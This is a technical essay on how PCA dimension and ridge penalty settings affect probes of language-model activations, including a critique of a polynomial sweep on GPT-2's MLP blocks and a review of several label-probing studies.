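Moscovich and Rosset (2019) show in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that preprocessing the whole dataset before splitting it can bias cross-validation, even when the preprocessing doesn't use the target. The held-out rows help choose the transformation, so they no longer behave like new data passed through it. Many researchers apply PCA and scaling before the split because neither uses the target, and *The Elements of Statistical Learning* describes selecting the highest-variance predictors before cross-validation as safe.

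Preprocessing the full dataset before splitting it can bias the validation error in either direction. In Moscovich and Rosset's main example, an analyst keeps the highest-variance features from the full dataset and then fits a linear regression, and the validation error is higher than the true error. In another, the analyst merges rare categories before splitting, and the direction of the bias depends on the noise level and the size of the validation set. They also cite a study of gene-expression data by Hornung and colleagues in which PCA before the split made the results look too good. Of 20 *Science* papers published over a year and a half that used cross-validated prediction, Moscovich and Rosset found that seven had preprocessed the full dataset first, one of them with PCA.

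The bias is probably small for a probe of δ. In a simplified version of the feature-selection example, the bias goes to zero as the number of rows grows, and approaches the ratio of features to rows as the number of features grows. For GPT-2 small, with 768 coordinates and 70,000 rows, that ratio is about 0.01. Label probes are more prone to this bias. Kazei, for example, has 784 questions and 2,048 coordinates, and fits the scaler and PCA inside each training fold.

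Following the rule takes almost no extra work. The analysis fits each transformation on the training rows, fits the regression on the transformed training rows, then applies both unchanged to the held-out rows. The rule covers the PCA of the inputs, the PCA of δ, any scaling of scores or polynomial terms, the search for α, and the linear map that defines δ. That map uses the block's outputs, so fitting it on all rows would leak information about the held-out targets.

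The number of δ components, the polynomial degree and the set of terms should stay the same in every cell. Changing the number of δ components along with k would also change the denominator of R², so R² would not measure the same thing in every cell.

### Splitting by document

A random split of tokens puts neighbours from the same sentence in both the training and held-out sets, which can seriously distort the scores. Feghhi and colleagues compared random splits with splits that kept each passage whole, using GPT2-XL's layers to predict brain scans of people reading. The ranking of layers nearly reversed, with a correlation between the two sets of scores of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Under random splits, features that encoded only which scans were close together in the same passage outperformed the language model. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for such studies,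 reports the same pattern in two other datasets, with scores highest for shuffled folds, lower for contiguous ones, and lower again after trimming the edges where two folds meet.

The analogy to brain scans is limited because their noise persists from one moment to the next, while δ contains no noise. But a document repeats words and topics, so a random split gives many held-out tokens a near-copy in the training set, which can inflate a flexible regression's held-out score. Whipp used contiguous folds for the linear fit because neighbouring windows of text are correlated.

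Many corpora are ordered, so cutting one in half from left to right can produce halves that differ in content. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) notes this problem in Wikipedia, which is ordered by page creation date, and shuffles whole documents with a fixed random seed before cutting. A probing experiment can do the same and drop any window of text that straddles the cut.

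Every cell should use the same split. Some documents are harder to predict than others, and with a shared split that difficulty cancels when one cell's score is subtracted from another's. Suppose each cell's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across folds, and the scores of two cells have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of just under 0.01. On separate splits it would be 0.042, more than twice the tolerance suggested above.

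To compute the intervals, the analysis stores each test document's squared error in each cell, resamples the documents with replacement about a thousand times, and recomputes every score and difference each time. It resamples documents rather than tokens because 30,000 tokens from a hundred articles are far from 30,000 independent observations. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) applies the same logic to brain data, resampling participants instead of individual sensors. The bootstrap holds the training set fixed, so repeating the sweep over several splits is still worthwhile. New random seeds on the same split add nothing, since ridge regression has an exact solution.

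### Controls

A flat, low surface could mean that δ has no polynomial structure or that the pipeline could not detect it. Three controls help distinguish these possibilities.

In a **shuffled-target control**, the analyst breaks the link between inputs and δ, then reruns the grid. Shuffling individual tokens also destroys the similarity between neighbours, which makes the control too easy to beat. Jia's controls include circular shifts, which slide one sequence along the other and preserve that similarity. The analyst can shift δ along the text in the same way, separately within the training and test sets.

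The right benchmark for a cell is its own score on shuffled targets, which may be well below zero. In the earlier example, where 7,000 features explain 10% of the target's variance, unpenalised least squares scores about zero on new inputs but should score about −0.11 on shuffled targets. The gap shows that the features do help predict the target, even though overfitting lowers the score to about zero. A clearly positive score on shuffled targets suggests leakage.

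The p-value is (c + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and c is the number that do at least as well as the real data. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula with 1,000 random splits to test a delay in grammar learning. A test of the whole grid compares the grid's highest score with the highest score from each shuffled grid.

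**A planted signal.** Add a known nonlinear function of the input to δ and check how much of it the probe recovers. A convenient choice is

g(x) = c (t² − 1), where t = z_j / √λ_j

Here z_j is the input's score on principal direction j and λ_j is the variance along it. If t is normally distributed, g has no correlation with any linear function of x. Activations are not exactly normal, so the analyst should also subtract from g its best linear fit on x. The constant c sets the size of the added signal, for instance 5% of the variance of the new target. The signal should go into one of the leading directions of δ, or the PCA of δ may remove it.

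If the probe originally scored 0.04 and recovers all of the planted signal, the new score will be 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05, or about 0.09. If it recovers none, the score will fall slightly, to 0.038.

The test first adds the signal to a high-variance direction, such as j = 5, where the probe should recover it at every k on the grid. It then adds the signal to a low-variance direction, such as j = 300, where the probe can be expected to recover it only at k = 400 and k = 768. Even at those values, a strong penalty may suppress the low-variance signal if the scores are unstandardised. Repeating the test with signal sizes of 1%, 2% and 5% gives each cell a detection limit, the smallest signal the probe reliably recovers there. A low score on the real δ rules out only structure above that limit.

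Other planted shapes test other parts of the method. A product of two components tests the cross terms. A switch, equal to +1 when t is positive and −1 otherwise, tests how well a polynomial fits a function that isn't smooth. For normally distributed t, a cubic explains 29% of the variance that a straight line misses, so even a switch should produce a visible score if it depends on a single direction within the top k.

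A more flexible reference model, trained on the same data, shows how much of δ can be recovered. Whipp trained a network with one hidden layer as such a control. On the eleventh block of GPT-2, total R² was 0.736 for the linear map, 0.746 for the layer of pairwise products and 0.768 for the network. The products therefore recovered 4% of the linear residual, and the network 12%. This control is better than none, but it doesn't show whether the rest is hard to learn or the network was too small. A wider network, with as many hidden neurons as the block itself, would be more informative.

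The analyst should train the reference model twice, once on all 768 coordinates and once on the k PCA scores that the polynomial receives. The drop in performance from the first to the second measures what compression loses, without assuming anything about polynomials.

### What each outcome would mean

| Scores in the chosen region | Controls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low and flat | Probe recovers both planted signals; reference scores high on the same k inputs | The polynomial form fails, and k and α are not the cause |
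| Low and flat | Probe misses the low-variance signal except at large k | The failure holds only for the directions that the smaller k retain |
| Low and flat | Probe misses both planted signals | The fit is too weak to support any conclusion |
| Low and flat | Probe recovers both planted signals; reference also scores low | Either δ is hard to learn from this much data or the reference is too small |
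| High and flat | Shuffled targets score zero or below | The polynomial form succeeds, whatever the choice of k and α |
| High and flat | Shuffled targets also score high | Information is leaking from the held-out rows |
| Rising towards an edge of the grid | Any | The grid is too small and needs extending |
| Different along a row or column by more than the tolerance | Planted signals vary in the same way | The result depends on the settings, and a single cell cannot represent it |

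Intermediate cases are likely. For instance, a probe may recover a 5% signal but miss a 2% one, and then the claim must be limited to structure above 5%.

### What to report

A reader who wants to check the result needs the following for each cell, in a table or a data file:

- the number of training and test rows, the number of documents they come from, and how the analyst split them
- the number of polynomial terms, the degree, and whether the list includes cross terms
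- k and the retained variance, measured on the training rows
- α, the convention for the loss (sum or average over rows), any scaling of the features, and the effective degrees of freedom
- training and held-out R², with an interval for the held-out score and for its difference from a reference cell
- the scores on shuffled targets and the smallest planted signal recovered in high- and low-variance directions

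The report should also list every layer and model in the sweep and state whether the analyst chose them before or after seeing any scores.

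## What did the published sweep on GPT-2's MLP blocks find?

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh tested whether the linear residuals of GPT-2 small have a simple polynomial form and concluded that they don't. A single table in the appendix reports the sweep over k and α, which Balogh uses to argue that the conclusion doesn't depend on these settings. The sweep covers sixteen combinations, all at one layer and one polynomial degree, so it supports that argument only to the extent that those sixteen fits resemble the ones behind the main result.

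### Scores at the default settings

For the main experiment, Balogh took 100,000 tokens of WikiText-103 and kept the 10% with the longest δ vectors, where the linear map's error is largest. The fits used the default settings (k = 50, α = 1) and polynomials of degree 2 to 7. Balogh numbers the layers from 0, so Layer 9 is the tenth MLP block and Layer 11 is the last. Held-out R² never exceeded 0.06 at Layer 9 or 0.26 at Layer 11.

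Balogh's abstract gives 0.06 as the upper limit for "highly nonlinear layers". That is true of Layer 9 but not Layer 11, where the polynomials explained about a quarter of the variance in δ. Layer 11 also has the longest δ on average of any layer (44.1, against 28.1 at Layer 9).

Some of that 0.26 may not come from curvature. Least squares makes δ uncorrelated with the inputs across all the tokens used in the linear fit, but not necessarily within a subset chosen for its large residuals. For example, if y = x³ and x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best line is 3x, and no straight line can predict the remainder, δ = x³ − 3x, across all draws. But among the 10% of draws with the largest |δ|, a new straight line explains about 40% of the variance of δ. A degree-1 fit on the same tokens would show how much of the 0.26 is linear, but the published degrees start at 2.

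At Layer 9, higher degrees scored lower, which Balogh attributes to overfitting. This is plausible, and it also suggests that the penalty of α = 1 was too weak for those degrees. Keeping a tenth of the tokens leaves about 7,000 for training. A degree-7 polynomial with only powers of single components has 350 terms, and if those terms were useless, fitting them would lower held-out R² by about 0.05, as much as the polynomials' entire score. Including products of different components would cause far more overfitting. A stronger penalty might have recovered some of the loss, but the sweep used only degree 3.

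Balogh also added context from the three tokens on either side, but this brought no improvement. The result is weak evidence about the shape of the function, because an MLP block processes each position separately. Neighbouring tokens could help only by serving as a proxy for information that PCA had discarded.

### Looking for polynomial pieces

A function that a single polynomial fits poorly may still be simple within separate regions of its input space. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved in 2018 that a network with piecewise-linear activations divides its input space into regions and applies a different affine map in each. GELU is close to piecewise linear, so the same should hold approximately for GPT-2. Balogh therefore split the high-residual tokens of Layer 9 into clusters, fitted a polynomial within each, and assigned every held-out token to the cluster with the nearest centre.

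| Clustering method | What it groups by | Average held-out R² | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Inputs | −0.068 | 0.021 |
| k-means | Direction of δ | −0.023 | 0.008 |
| k-means | Inputs and δ together | −0.061 | 0.020 |
| Spectral clustering | Direction of δ | −2.182 | 0.013 |
| UMAP, then k-means | Direction of δ | −0.030 | −0.021 |

(k-means groups points around centres, spectral clustering groups them by a network of similarities, and UMAP squeezes the data into a few dimensions first.)

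The table is weak evidence for Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinearity "is not a mixture of smooth functions". An average score of −2.182 means that the squared error was more than three times the variance, while a strong enough penalty would have raised the score to about zero. So at least some of these regressions overfitted badly, and the sweep over α did not include them.

The milder negative scores are hard to interpret without a shuffled-target control. If 7,000 training tokens were split equally among four clusters, a cubic using only powers of 50 components, with no cross terms, would score about −0.09 on noise. An average of −0.023 would then suggest real structure. With more clusters, the score on noise would be even lower.

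The method also doesn't match the theorem. The block has 3,072 neurons, and every different pattern of neurons above and below their bends could define a separate region. A handful of clusters can't isolate regions that small, so each cluster would still mix a great many affine maps.

The search's one success was a cubic that scored 0.45 on held-out data for paragraph-break tokens at Layer 11. When Balogh replaced the block's output on those tokens with the cubic's prediction, perplexity improved by 0.1%, which Balogh calls within noise. Balogh attributes the cubic's success to paragraph breaks triggering one consistent pattern of neurons, which happens to resemble a low-degree polynomial.

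A simpler explanation is that all these inputs come from the same token, so they probably occupy a small part of the input space, and almost any smooth function looks like a low-degree polynomial over a small enough range. Either way, the 0.45 is an accidental positive control, because it shows that the regression can find polynomial structure in δ when there is enough of it. It doesn't show that the regression would find the same structure at Layer 9 or across different kinds of tokens.

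### The sixteen scores

Balogh ran the sweep at Layer 9 with degree-3 polynomials on 100,000 tokens. The cells show held-out R², and the last column shows its relative fall between α = 1 and α = 100.

| PCA components (k) | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 28% |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 27% |
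| 100 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 26% |

Balogh concludes that R² stays near 0.04 whatever the settings, "confirming that the polynomial failure is not an artifact of hyperparameter choices". That is a fair reading of the fits in the table, where even the highest R² is 0.043. Replacing k = 50 and α = 1 with any of the other fifteen combinations tested does not produce a good cubic fit at Layer 9.

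The scores range from 0.028 to 0.043, which is also within the tolerance of 0.02 suggested earlier for absolute changes. They are less stable in relative terms, falling by more than a quarter between α = 1 and α = 100 at every k. That would matter if such scores were used to rank layers, because a layer at 0.03 and a layer at 0.04 could differ only in how strongly the penalty acted on each.

The ridge penalty α accounts for 88% of the variance across the sixteen scores, the number of PCA components k for 11%, and their interaction for the remaining 1%. Because the interaction is so small, varying one setting at a time would have given similar results, though it took the full grid to establish this.

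The fall at α = 100 shows that this penalty did change the fit. With 70,000 training tokens, a penalty of 100 barely shrinks a lone feature of unit variance, so some of the terms that help predict δ, or some combinations of them, must have a variance small enough for the penalty to suppress. The columns for 0.1 and 1 are nearly identical, however, so the four penalties amount to about three distinct levels.

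The score is 0.039 with ten PCA components and barely rises with a hundred. This could mean that the nonlinearity depends on few directions, or that most of δ depends on directions beyond the hundredth or on products that the regression didn't include. The grid stops at 100 of 768 components, so it lacks the full-dimension run that could rule out discarded directions as the cause of the low score.

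Balogh gives no confidence intervals for any polynomial score, although the paper does give them, from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, for its results on individual neurons. Differences of 0.001 or 0.002 between cells are therefore not worth interpreting. The fall in scores towards α = 100 is more credible because it appears at every k, but the four rows presumably share the same tokens, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

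### What the method section leaves out

Balogh does not specify which tokens the sweep used, how many components of δ it kept, or which polynomial terms it included. Any of these details would change what the table means. A footnote names a code repository, discrete-charm-mlp, that might specify all three. The repository could not be opened and did not appear in web searches, so it is unclear whether the code is public.

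Balogh labels the main scores as coming from the top 10% of tokens by residual size, but describes the sweep only as using 100,000 tokens. The sweep's training set could have had 70,000 tokens, or 7,000 if it also used only the top 10%. Layer 9's best main score, 0.06, is higher than any score in the sweep, so it came from a different degree, split or set of tokens.

The choice of polynomial terms matters more. A full degree-7 list on 50 components is far too long to fit, so the main experiment must have restricted the terms, and the sweep probably did so in the same way. There is a clue in the scores. When features predict a target poorly, each useless term lowers held-out R² by roughly one divided by the number of training tokens. Raising k from 20 to 100 adds 240 terms to a cubic that has only powers of single components. With 70,000 training tokens, 240 useless terms would lower R² by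 about 0.003, and the scores in the table fall by 0.003 to 0.005. With 7,000 training tokens, the drop would be about 0.036, so the added components would have had to supply almost exactly enough signal to cancel it.

A cubic with every cross term fits the pattern much worse. Even with 70,000 training tokens, it would have one term for every three tokens at k = 50 and would overfit severely. A stronger penalty would raise its score, but in every row a stronger penalty lowers the score from α = 1 upwards. Balogh most likely fitted powers of single components to all 100,000 tokens. This is an inference from sixteen rounded numbers, and it relies on a formula for well-behaved features, which activations often are not. If it is right, the sweep tested different tokens from the main experiment, and neither experiment could detect an interaction between two components.

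A simple target can look unpredictable to a probe without interaction terms. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a study of label probes, tests polynomial probes on a parity task, in which the label depends on N parts jointly. Probes of degree below N scored at chance, while a probe of degree N succeeded. The study also tests subject–verb agreement, where the label depends on the product of the subject's number and the verb's. Across three sizes of the Pythia language model, a probe built around a single product beat a linear one by 17 to 20 percentage points. Adding powers of the separate parts would not replace the product, because for two independent variables that each equal +1 or −1, the product has no correlation with any function of either one alone.

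The R² score covers only the components of δ kept after compression. If those components held 80% of the variance of δ, a pooled R² of 0.04 on them would be 0.032 on the whole. Balogh doesn't give that percentage or explain how the R² combines the components. Pooling their errors gives the largest components the most weight. Averaging one R² per component, which is scikit-learn's default, weights them all equally, so an average of 0.02 could hide one well-predicted component among fifty.

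### The layer without a sweep

The sweep covers the layer where polynomials did worst. Balogh reports no sweep for layer 11, where the best score was 0.26 and a different k or α could most easily change the conclusion.

The Layer 9 results don't show how Layer 11 would respond to k or the penalty. If the penalty lowered Layer 11's score by the same proportion as Layer 9's, the score would fall from 0.26 to about 0.19 at α = 100, well outside an absolute tolerance of 0.02. The score might also rise with k, since the Layer 9 table doesn't show which of Layer 11's input directions matter. The claim that "polynomials fail" would then need a threshold, because a cubic that explains a quarter of δ is a poor replacement for the block but hardly evidence that the block has no polynomial structure.

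### Binary routing, the alternative account

Balogh takes the polynomials' failure as support for a different description of the MLP block, "binary routing," in which neurons act as switches that determine which tokens get substantial nonlinear processing, while the signals passing through remain continuous. In the main example, at Layer 11, seven "consensus" neurons fire on most ordinary tokens, and an eighth, number 2123, fires mainly when they don't. When none of the seven fires, neuron 2123 fires on 94.7% of tokens and the block's output has an average length of 194. When all seven fire, those figures drop to 0.5% and 70.

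Balogh tested 1,000 random groups of neurons with broadly similar firing rates, and none showed as steep a gradient. An untrained copy of GPT-2 showed no gradient. The pattern also tracks how much the model depends on the block. Deleting the block's output raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven neurons fired and by 10.1% where all of them did. Deleting neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so Balogh treats it as an indicator of the switch rather than its cause.

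These firing patterns were found without PCA or ridge regression, so they would hold even if the sweep turned out to be uninformative. Other parts of the argument are weaker. To show that on/off values are enough to capture the routing decision, Balogh used eight neurons to predict whether a token was among the 25% with the most nonlinear processing. On/off values were right 79.2% of the time and continuous values 78.8%. But always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so the continuous values carried little predictive information that could be lost by reducing them to on/off.

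The evidence that routing explains the polynomials' poor fit is also weak. One clean switch along a retained direction would score far above Layer 9's 0.04, since a cubic captures 29% of a switch's nonlinear part when the input is normally distributed. Switching could explain so low a score only if Layer 9 had many switches along different directions, or switches that depend on directions or products missing from the regression. Balogh found seven consensus neurons at Layer 11 and none at Layer 9, yet the polynomials did about six times better at Layer 11. If switching caused the poor fit, we would expect them to do worse there, though two layers are too few to establish a trend.

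The companion paper on compression supports a more modest version of the idea. Balogh trained a small gate to choose between the full block and its linear replacement for each token. In GPT-2, the gate could send 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Many tokens evidently need little nonlinear processing. This is compatible with routing, but it would also be true of a smooth function that is nearly flat over most of its inputs.

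The eight-neuron pattern did not replicate cleanly in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, the next two sizes up. In Medium, Balogh found that neuron 2123 fired on about 2% of tokens however many of the other seven were active. In Large's last layer, its firing rate rose from 1.6% when none of the other seven fired to 10.1% when three did, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2 small. These tests reused the neuron numbers from GPT-2 small, but neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks, so the failure to replicate shows only that the numbers don't transfer. Balogh left the search for each model's own switching neurons to later work, and suggested that sharp switching may be specific to small models because their MLP blocks are narrow.

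A follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), also narrows the claim within GPT-2 small. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* describes consensus structure in six of the twelve layers, but *Darkness Visible* finds nothing comparable to Layer 11 at any earlier layer. It also reports a very different firing rate for neuron 2123, though under a slightly different definition. Balogh now predicts that larger models will have the same structure in their last layer. If so, the test in GPT-2 Medium would have missed it even with the right neurons, because it looked at Layer 11 of 24.

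## How sensitive are probes that predict labels from activations?

A label probe has the same two settings as a probe of δ, but it predicts a property of the text that someone has labelled, such as whether an answer is correct. A typical study has only a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples, each with several thousand coordinates. When coordinates outnumber examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the training set perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore compress the activations, penalise the coefficients, or do both.

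Label probes usually use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. It uses the same penalty on squared coefficients as ridge regression, but scikit-learn sets it through C = 1/α, so a larger C means a weaker penalty. Researchers score label probes by accuracy or by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

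### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) is an influential paper on checking a probe's capacity. It uses control tasks to test whether a high score reflects the activations or the probe's own ability to learn the task. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be class 7 and "runs" always class 2. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them on new text only by memorising which label goes with each word.

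Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that popular probes of ELMo, an older language model, were not selective. Dropout, a common way to limit the complexity of MLP probes, did little to improve selectivity, but other forms of regularisation did improve it.

A control task, unlike shuffled targets, keeps one regularity that carries over to new text, and it measures how easily the probe can exploit that regularity. The number of components k and the penalty α both limit how well the probe can do this, so selectivity can change across a sweep even when accuracy stays flat. For example, a probe might score 90% at both k = 20 and k = 500 while its control accuracy rises from 35% to 80%.

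Control tasks need items that recur, such as words, so probes whose examples are whole questions need other baselines. Kazei compares each probe with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject area, and counts only the probe's margin over the best classifier as evidence about the model's internal state.

### What four checks from 2026 compared

Two of the checks come from studies of writing style. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues trained probes to tell machine-generated text from human writing (*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, 2026). Yao, Anand and colleagues trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from requests for information (*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, 2026). Kazei probed for upcoming errors and refusals, and Sharma and colleagues probed for bracket depth, the number of brackets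 open at a given point in a sequence.

| Study | Model | Target | Settings compared | Result | Not varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B | Correct answers, refusals, questions about recent events | k = 4, 8, 16, 32, 48, 64 | Best-layer accuracy stays within 5 points | Penalty (C = 1) |
| Quaremba and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Machine or human text | k = 100 and no PCA | "Nearly identical" | Penalty |
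| Yao and colleagues | Several, up to 70 billion parameters | Rhetorical or informational question | k = 64 and no PCA, for one type of probe | AUROC differs by less than 1 point | Probe type, penalty |
| Sharma and colleagues | Two-layer transformer with 64 coordinates | Bracket depth | k = 8, 16, 32; separately, α = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 without PCA | R² never positive on longer or deeper sequences | Reduced k together with different penalties |

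None of these comparisons crosses k with the penalty.

Whether 5 points is a small range depends on the claim. Kazei's probe separates refusals from wrong answers 7.4 points better than the best baseline does, so it would still be ahead after a 5-point drop. For predicting whether an answer is correct, the margin is 2.4 points on all questions and 3.0 on questions about events before the model's training cutoff. A change of a few points could double or erase those margins, yet Kazei concludes that the hidden state adds little about correctness and that this doesn't depend on k. The sweep also takes the best of 29 layers at each k, so the best layer could change without affecting the reported score.

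Probes that predict refusals are stable because most of the usable signal lies in the directions that PCA keeps first. The top two components alone gave an accuracy of 86.9% and 16 components gave 89.4%, compared with 73.2% for always choosing the more common label.

Quaremba and colleagues trained probes on 1,500 examples per dataset, with 4,096 coordinates per layer. Without PCA, there are more coordinates than examples, so many solutions separate the training examples, and the penalty determines which one the probe reaches. If the coordinates are not rescaled, the penalty already shrinks the contribution of the low-variance directions that PCA would remove, so the probes with and without PCA may be almost the same. The comparison is good evidence that PCA does no harm here, but weak evidence that the discarded directions carry no information about the label. Fitting a probe only to the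 principal components after the hundredth would test that directly.

One of their two methods concatenates the 100 components from every layer. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 3,200 features, again more than the number of examples, so the penalty still matters after compression. They also report near-peak performance with fewer than 100 training examples. PCA on n examples gives at most n − 1 components, so refitting it on such a small sample would limit k.

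### A negative result that is stable without being flat

Sharma and colleagues trained depth probes on short or shallow bracket sequences and tested them on longer or deeper ones. No choice of k or α gave a positive R² on the new sequences. The scores themselves varied a good deal:

| Probe | Ordinary sequences | Longer sequences | Deeper sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 coordinates, α = 1 | 0.44 | −2.20 | −1.00 |
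| Top 10 components | 0.08 | −3.25 | −1.88 |

The claim that no setting extrapolates is robust, but the number of components (k) still matters. Keeping only ten removes most of the depth signal even on ordinary sequences.

The scores are probably negative because average depth rises from about 1 in ordinary sequences to about 5 in the deeper ones, a shift that neither setting can correct. A stronger penalty pulls predictions towards the training mean, and predicting a depth of 1 everywhere would give an R² of about −2 on the deeper sequences. The penalties may also have been too weak to change much. With 10,000 training tokens and coordinates of unit variance, α = 1,000 shrinks a coefficient by only about 9%.

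The probe can retain some information about depth even when its R² is negative. On the deeper sequences, its predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with the true values, so the best linear rescaling would raise R² from −1.00 to about 0.14. Sharma and colleagues use the correlation as their main measure because the change of scale distorts R².

### Small components can add up

Yao and colleagues used 64 components for all their probes but tested that choice only on the simplest, the difference-of-means probe. This probe subtracts the average activation for informational questions from the average for rhetorical ones, then scores each example by its projection onto the resulting direction. They kept 64 components for logistic regression and a support vector machine, which learn their weights by optimisation. They argue that later components are unlikely to help because the 64th explains well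 under 1% of the variance and every later one explains less.

Components that each hold a small share of the variance can together hold a large one. PCA on 3,200 tweets, the size of their larger training set, can yield 3,199 components. If each of the 3,135 after the 64th held 0.01% of the variance, together they would hold 31%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, reports a similar result. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, 128 components retained only 52.7% of the variance, and the rest was spread over components that averaged a few hundredths of a per cent each.

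Nor does a direction's variance determine how well it separates two classes. Suppose the activations have two independent directions within each class:

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within each class | 100 | 0.01 |
| Distance between class means | 10 | 0.3 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 1 | 3 |

Direction B holds about 0.03% of the total variance but separates the classes three times as well as direction A. If the classes are normally distributed, the AUROCs are:

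| Probe | A and B | A only |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Best linear probe | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The difference-of-means probe weights A by 10 and B by 0.3, so discarding B hardly changes its scores. The best linear probe divides each distance by the variance, which gives weights of 0.1 and 30, so it depends almost entirely on B. Kazei found a milder version of this contrast in Qwen3-1.7B. The difference-of-means direction had 96% of its length in the plane of the top two components, compared with 47% for the logistic probe.

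Yao and colleagues therefore ran their check on the probe least likely to be affected by what PCA removes. On the tweets, their trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9, while difference of means reached about 0.8 from the same 64 components, so weighting the components differently does help. Their choice of k may still be right. Quaremba and colleagues' logistic probes lost almost no performance at 100 components, and a probe on the full space could easily overfit the smaller rhetorical dataset, which has only 384 training examples. Settling this would require running logistic regression on the full space with its own tuned penalty.

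### Linear and MLP probes on the same components

An MLP probe can use combinations of coordinates that a linear probe can't, so researchers often treat the gap between their scores as a measure of how nonlinearly a model encodes a label. Jia and Mu compared the two probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT. They had the model solve problems step by step, inserted an error into one step, and made it continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

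Their probes predict which of these happens from activations at three token positions around the altered step. PCA reduces the 10,752 coordinates to 128, which both probes take as input. The linear probe is a logistic regression, and the MLP probe has one hidden layer of 256 units. On the three-way task, the MLP probe reached 75.3%, about 7 points above the linear probe. On the simpler task of predicting whether the model ignored the error, both reached about 80%.

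Jia and Mu found that accuracy changed by 3 points or less when they regrouped the cross-validation folds, dropped a token position or raised the number of examples from 2,000 to 5,000. Replacing keyword-rule labels with a language model's judgements had a much larger effect, lowering three-way accuracy from 99.9% to 75.0% on the same activations. None of their robustness checks varied k or the penalty.

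Some of the 7-point gap may come from class weighting rather than nonlinearity. The linear probe gave each class equal total weight in training, which sacrifices accuracy on the common class to do better on the rare ones. The description of the MLP probe doesn't include such weighting. About 67% of the examples belonged to one class, so always choosing that class would be nearly as accurate as the linear probe, which scored about 68%.

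Dropping PCA components can also create a gap in accuracy between linear and MLP probes. Suppose the first component z₁ is standard normal, the second is z₂ = 0.1(z₁² − 1), and the label is whether z₂ is positive. A linear probe on both components is perfectly accurate. Keeping only z₁ retains 98% of the variance, but logistic regression fits a slope of zero because z₁ and −z₁ have the same label. It always predicts the more common label and is right 68% of the time. An MLP probe can still recover the label from z₁ almost perfectly, so the gap grows from zero to about 32 percentage points even though the original activations encode the label linearly.

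PCA can also remove an MLP probe's advantage over a linear probe, for example when the label depends on the product of two components and PCA drops one of them.

For a given number of PCA components, a ridge penalty that suits one probe can leave the other badly overfitted because the two probes differ so much in size. With 128 components and three classes, the linear probe has 387 parameters and the MLP probe has about 34,000, while each fold has about 1,600 training examples. If trained on all 10,752 coordinates instead, the MLP probe would have about 2.8 million parameters.

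This also complicates a result from Quaremba and colleagues, who trained increasingly nonlinear MLP probes to detect machine-generated text. Scores fell as the probes became more complex, and they conclude that the boundary between the two kinds of text is mostly linear. Overfitting would produce the same pattern. An MLP probe can approximate a linear boundary, so with enough data and suitable regularisation it should roughly match the linear probe even when the boundary is linear. A fair comparison tunes each probe's penalty separately at every k and reports training scores alongside held-out ones. (Fitting a nonlinear probe to activations after removing their linearly predictable part is a different design with problems of its own.)

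### Stable accuracy, unstable direction

Researchers also use a linear probe's weights for steering, which means adding the probe's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If accuracy stays flat as the number of PCA components or the ridge penalty varies, that is only weak evidence that the direction is stable.

A probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so changing the weights along a direction in which activations barely vary hardly changes any score. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.0001. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, but their scores have a correlation of 0.99995. The number of PCA components, k, and the ridge penalty both limit the weight on x₂, so they help determine which of many almost equally predictive directions the probe uses.

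Kazei's study shows how k can restrict that choice. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was for typical refusal openings, and pushing activations along it made all 30 test answers begin as refusals. No direction within the probe's 16 components has a cosine above 0.37 with this feature, whereas a direction in the span of all 549 examples reaches 0.79. Adding the feature to the probe left its AUROC at about 0.94, so the probe's AUROC did not reveal that PCA had largely excluded the feature.

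Kazei also fitted the same probe before and after the model's final normalisation step. Accuracy was similar (88.9% before and 89.4% after), but the two probe directions had a cosine of only 0.49. Normalisation rescales the coordinates, which may explain part of this rotation. Despite their similar accuracy, the directions were not equally useful for steering. At the same relative strength, pushing along the pre-normalisation direction turned 41% of held-out wrong answers into refusal openings, compared with 92% for the post-normalisation direction.

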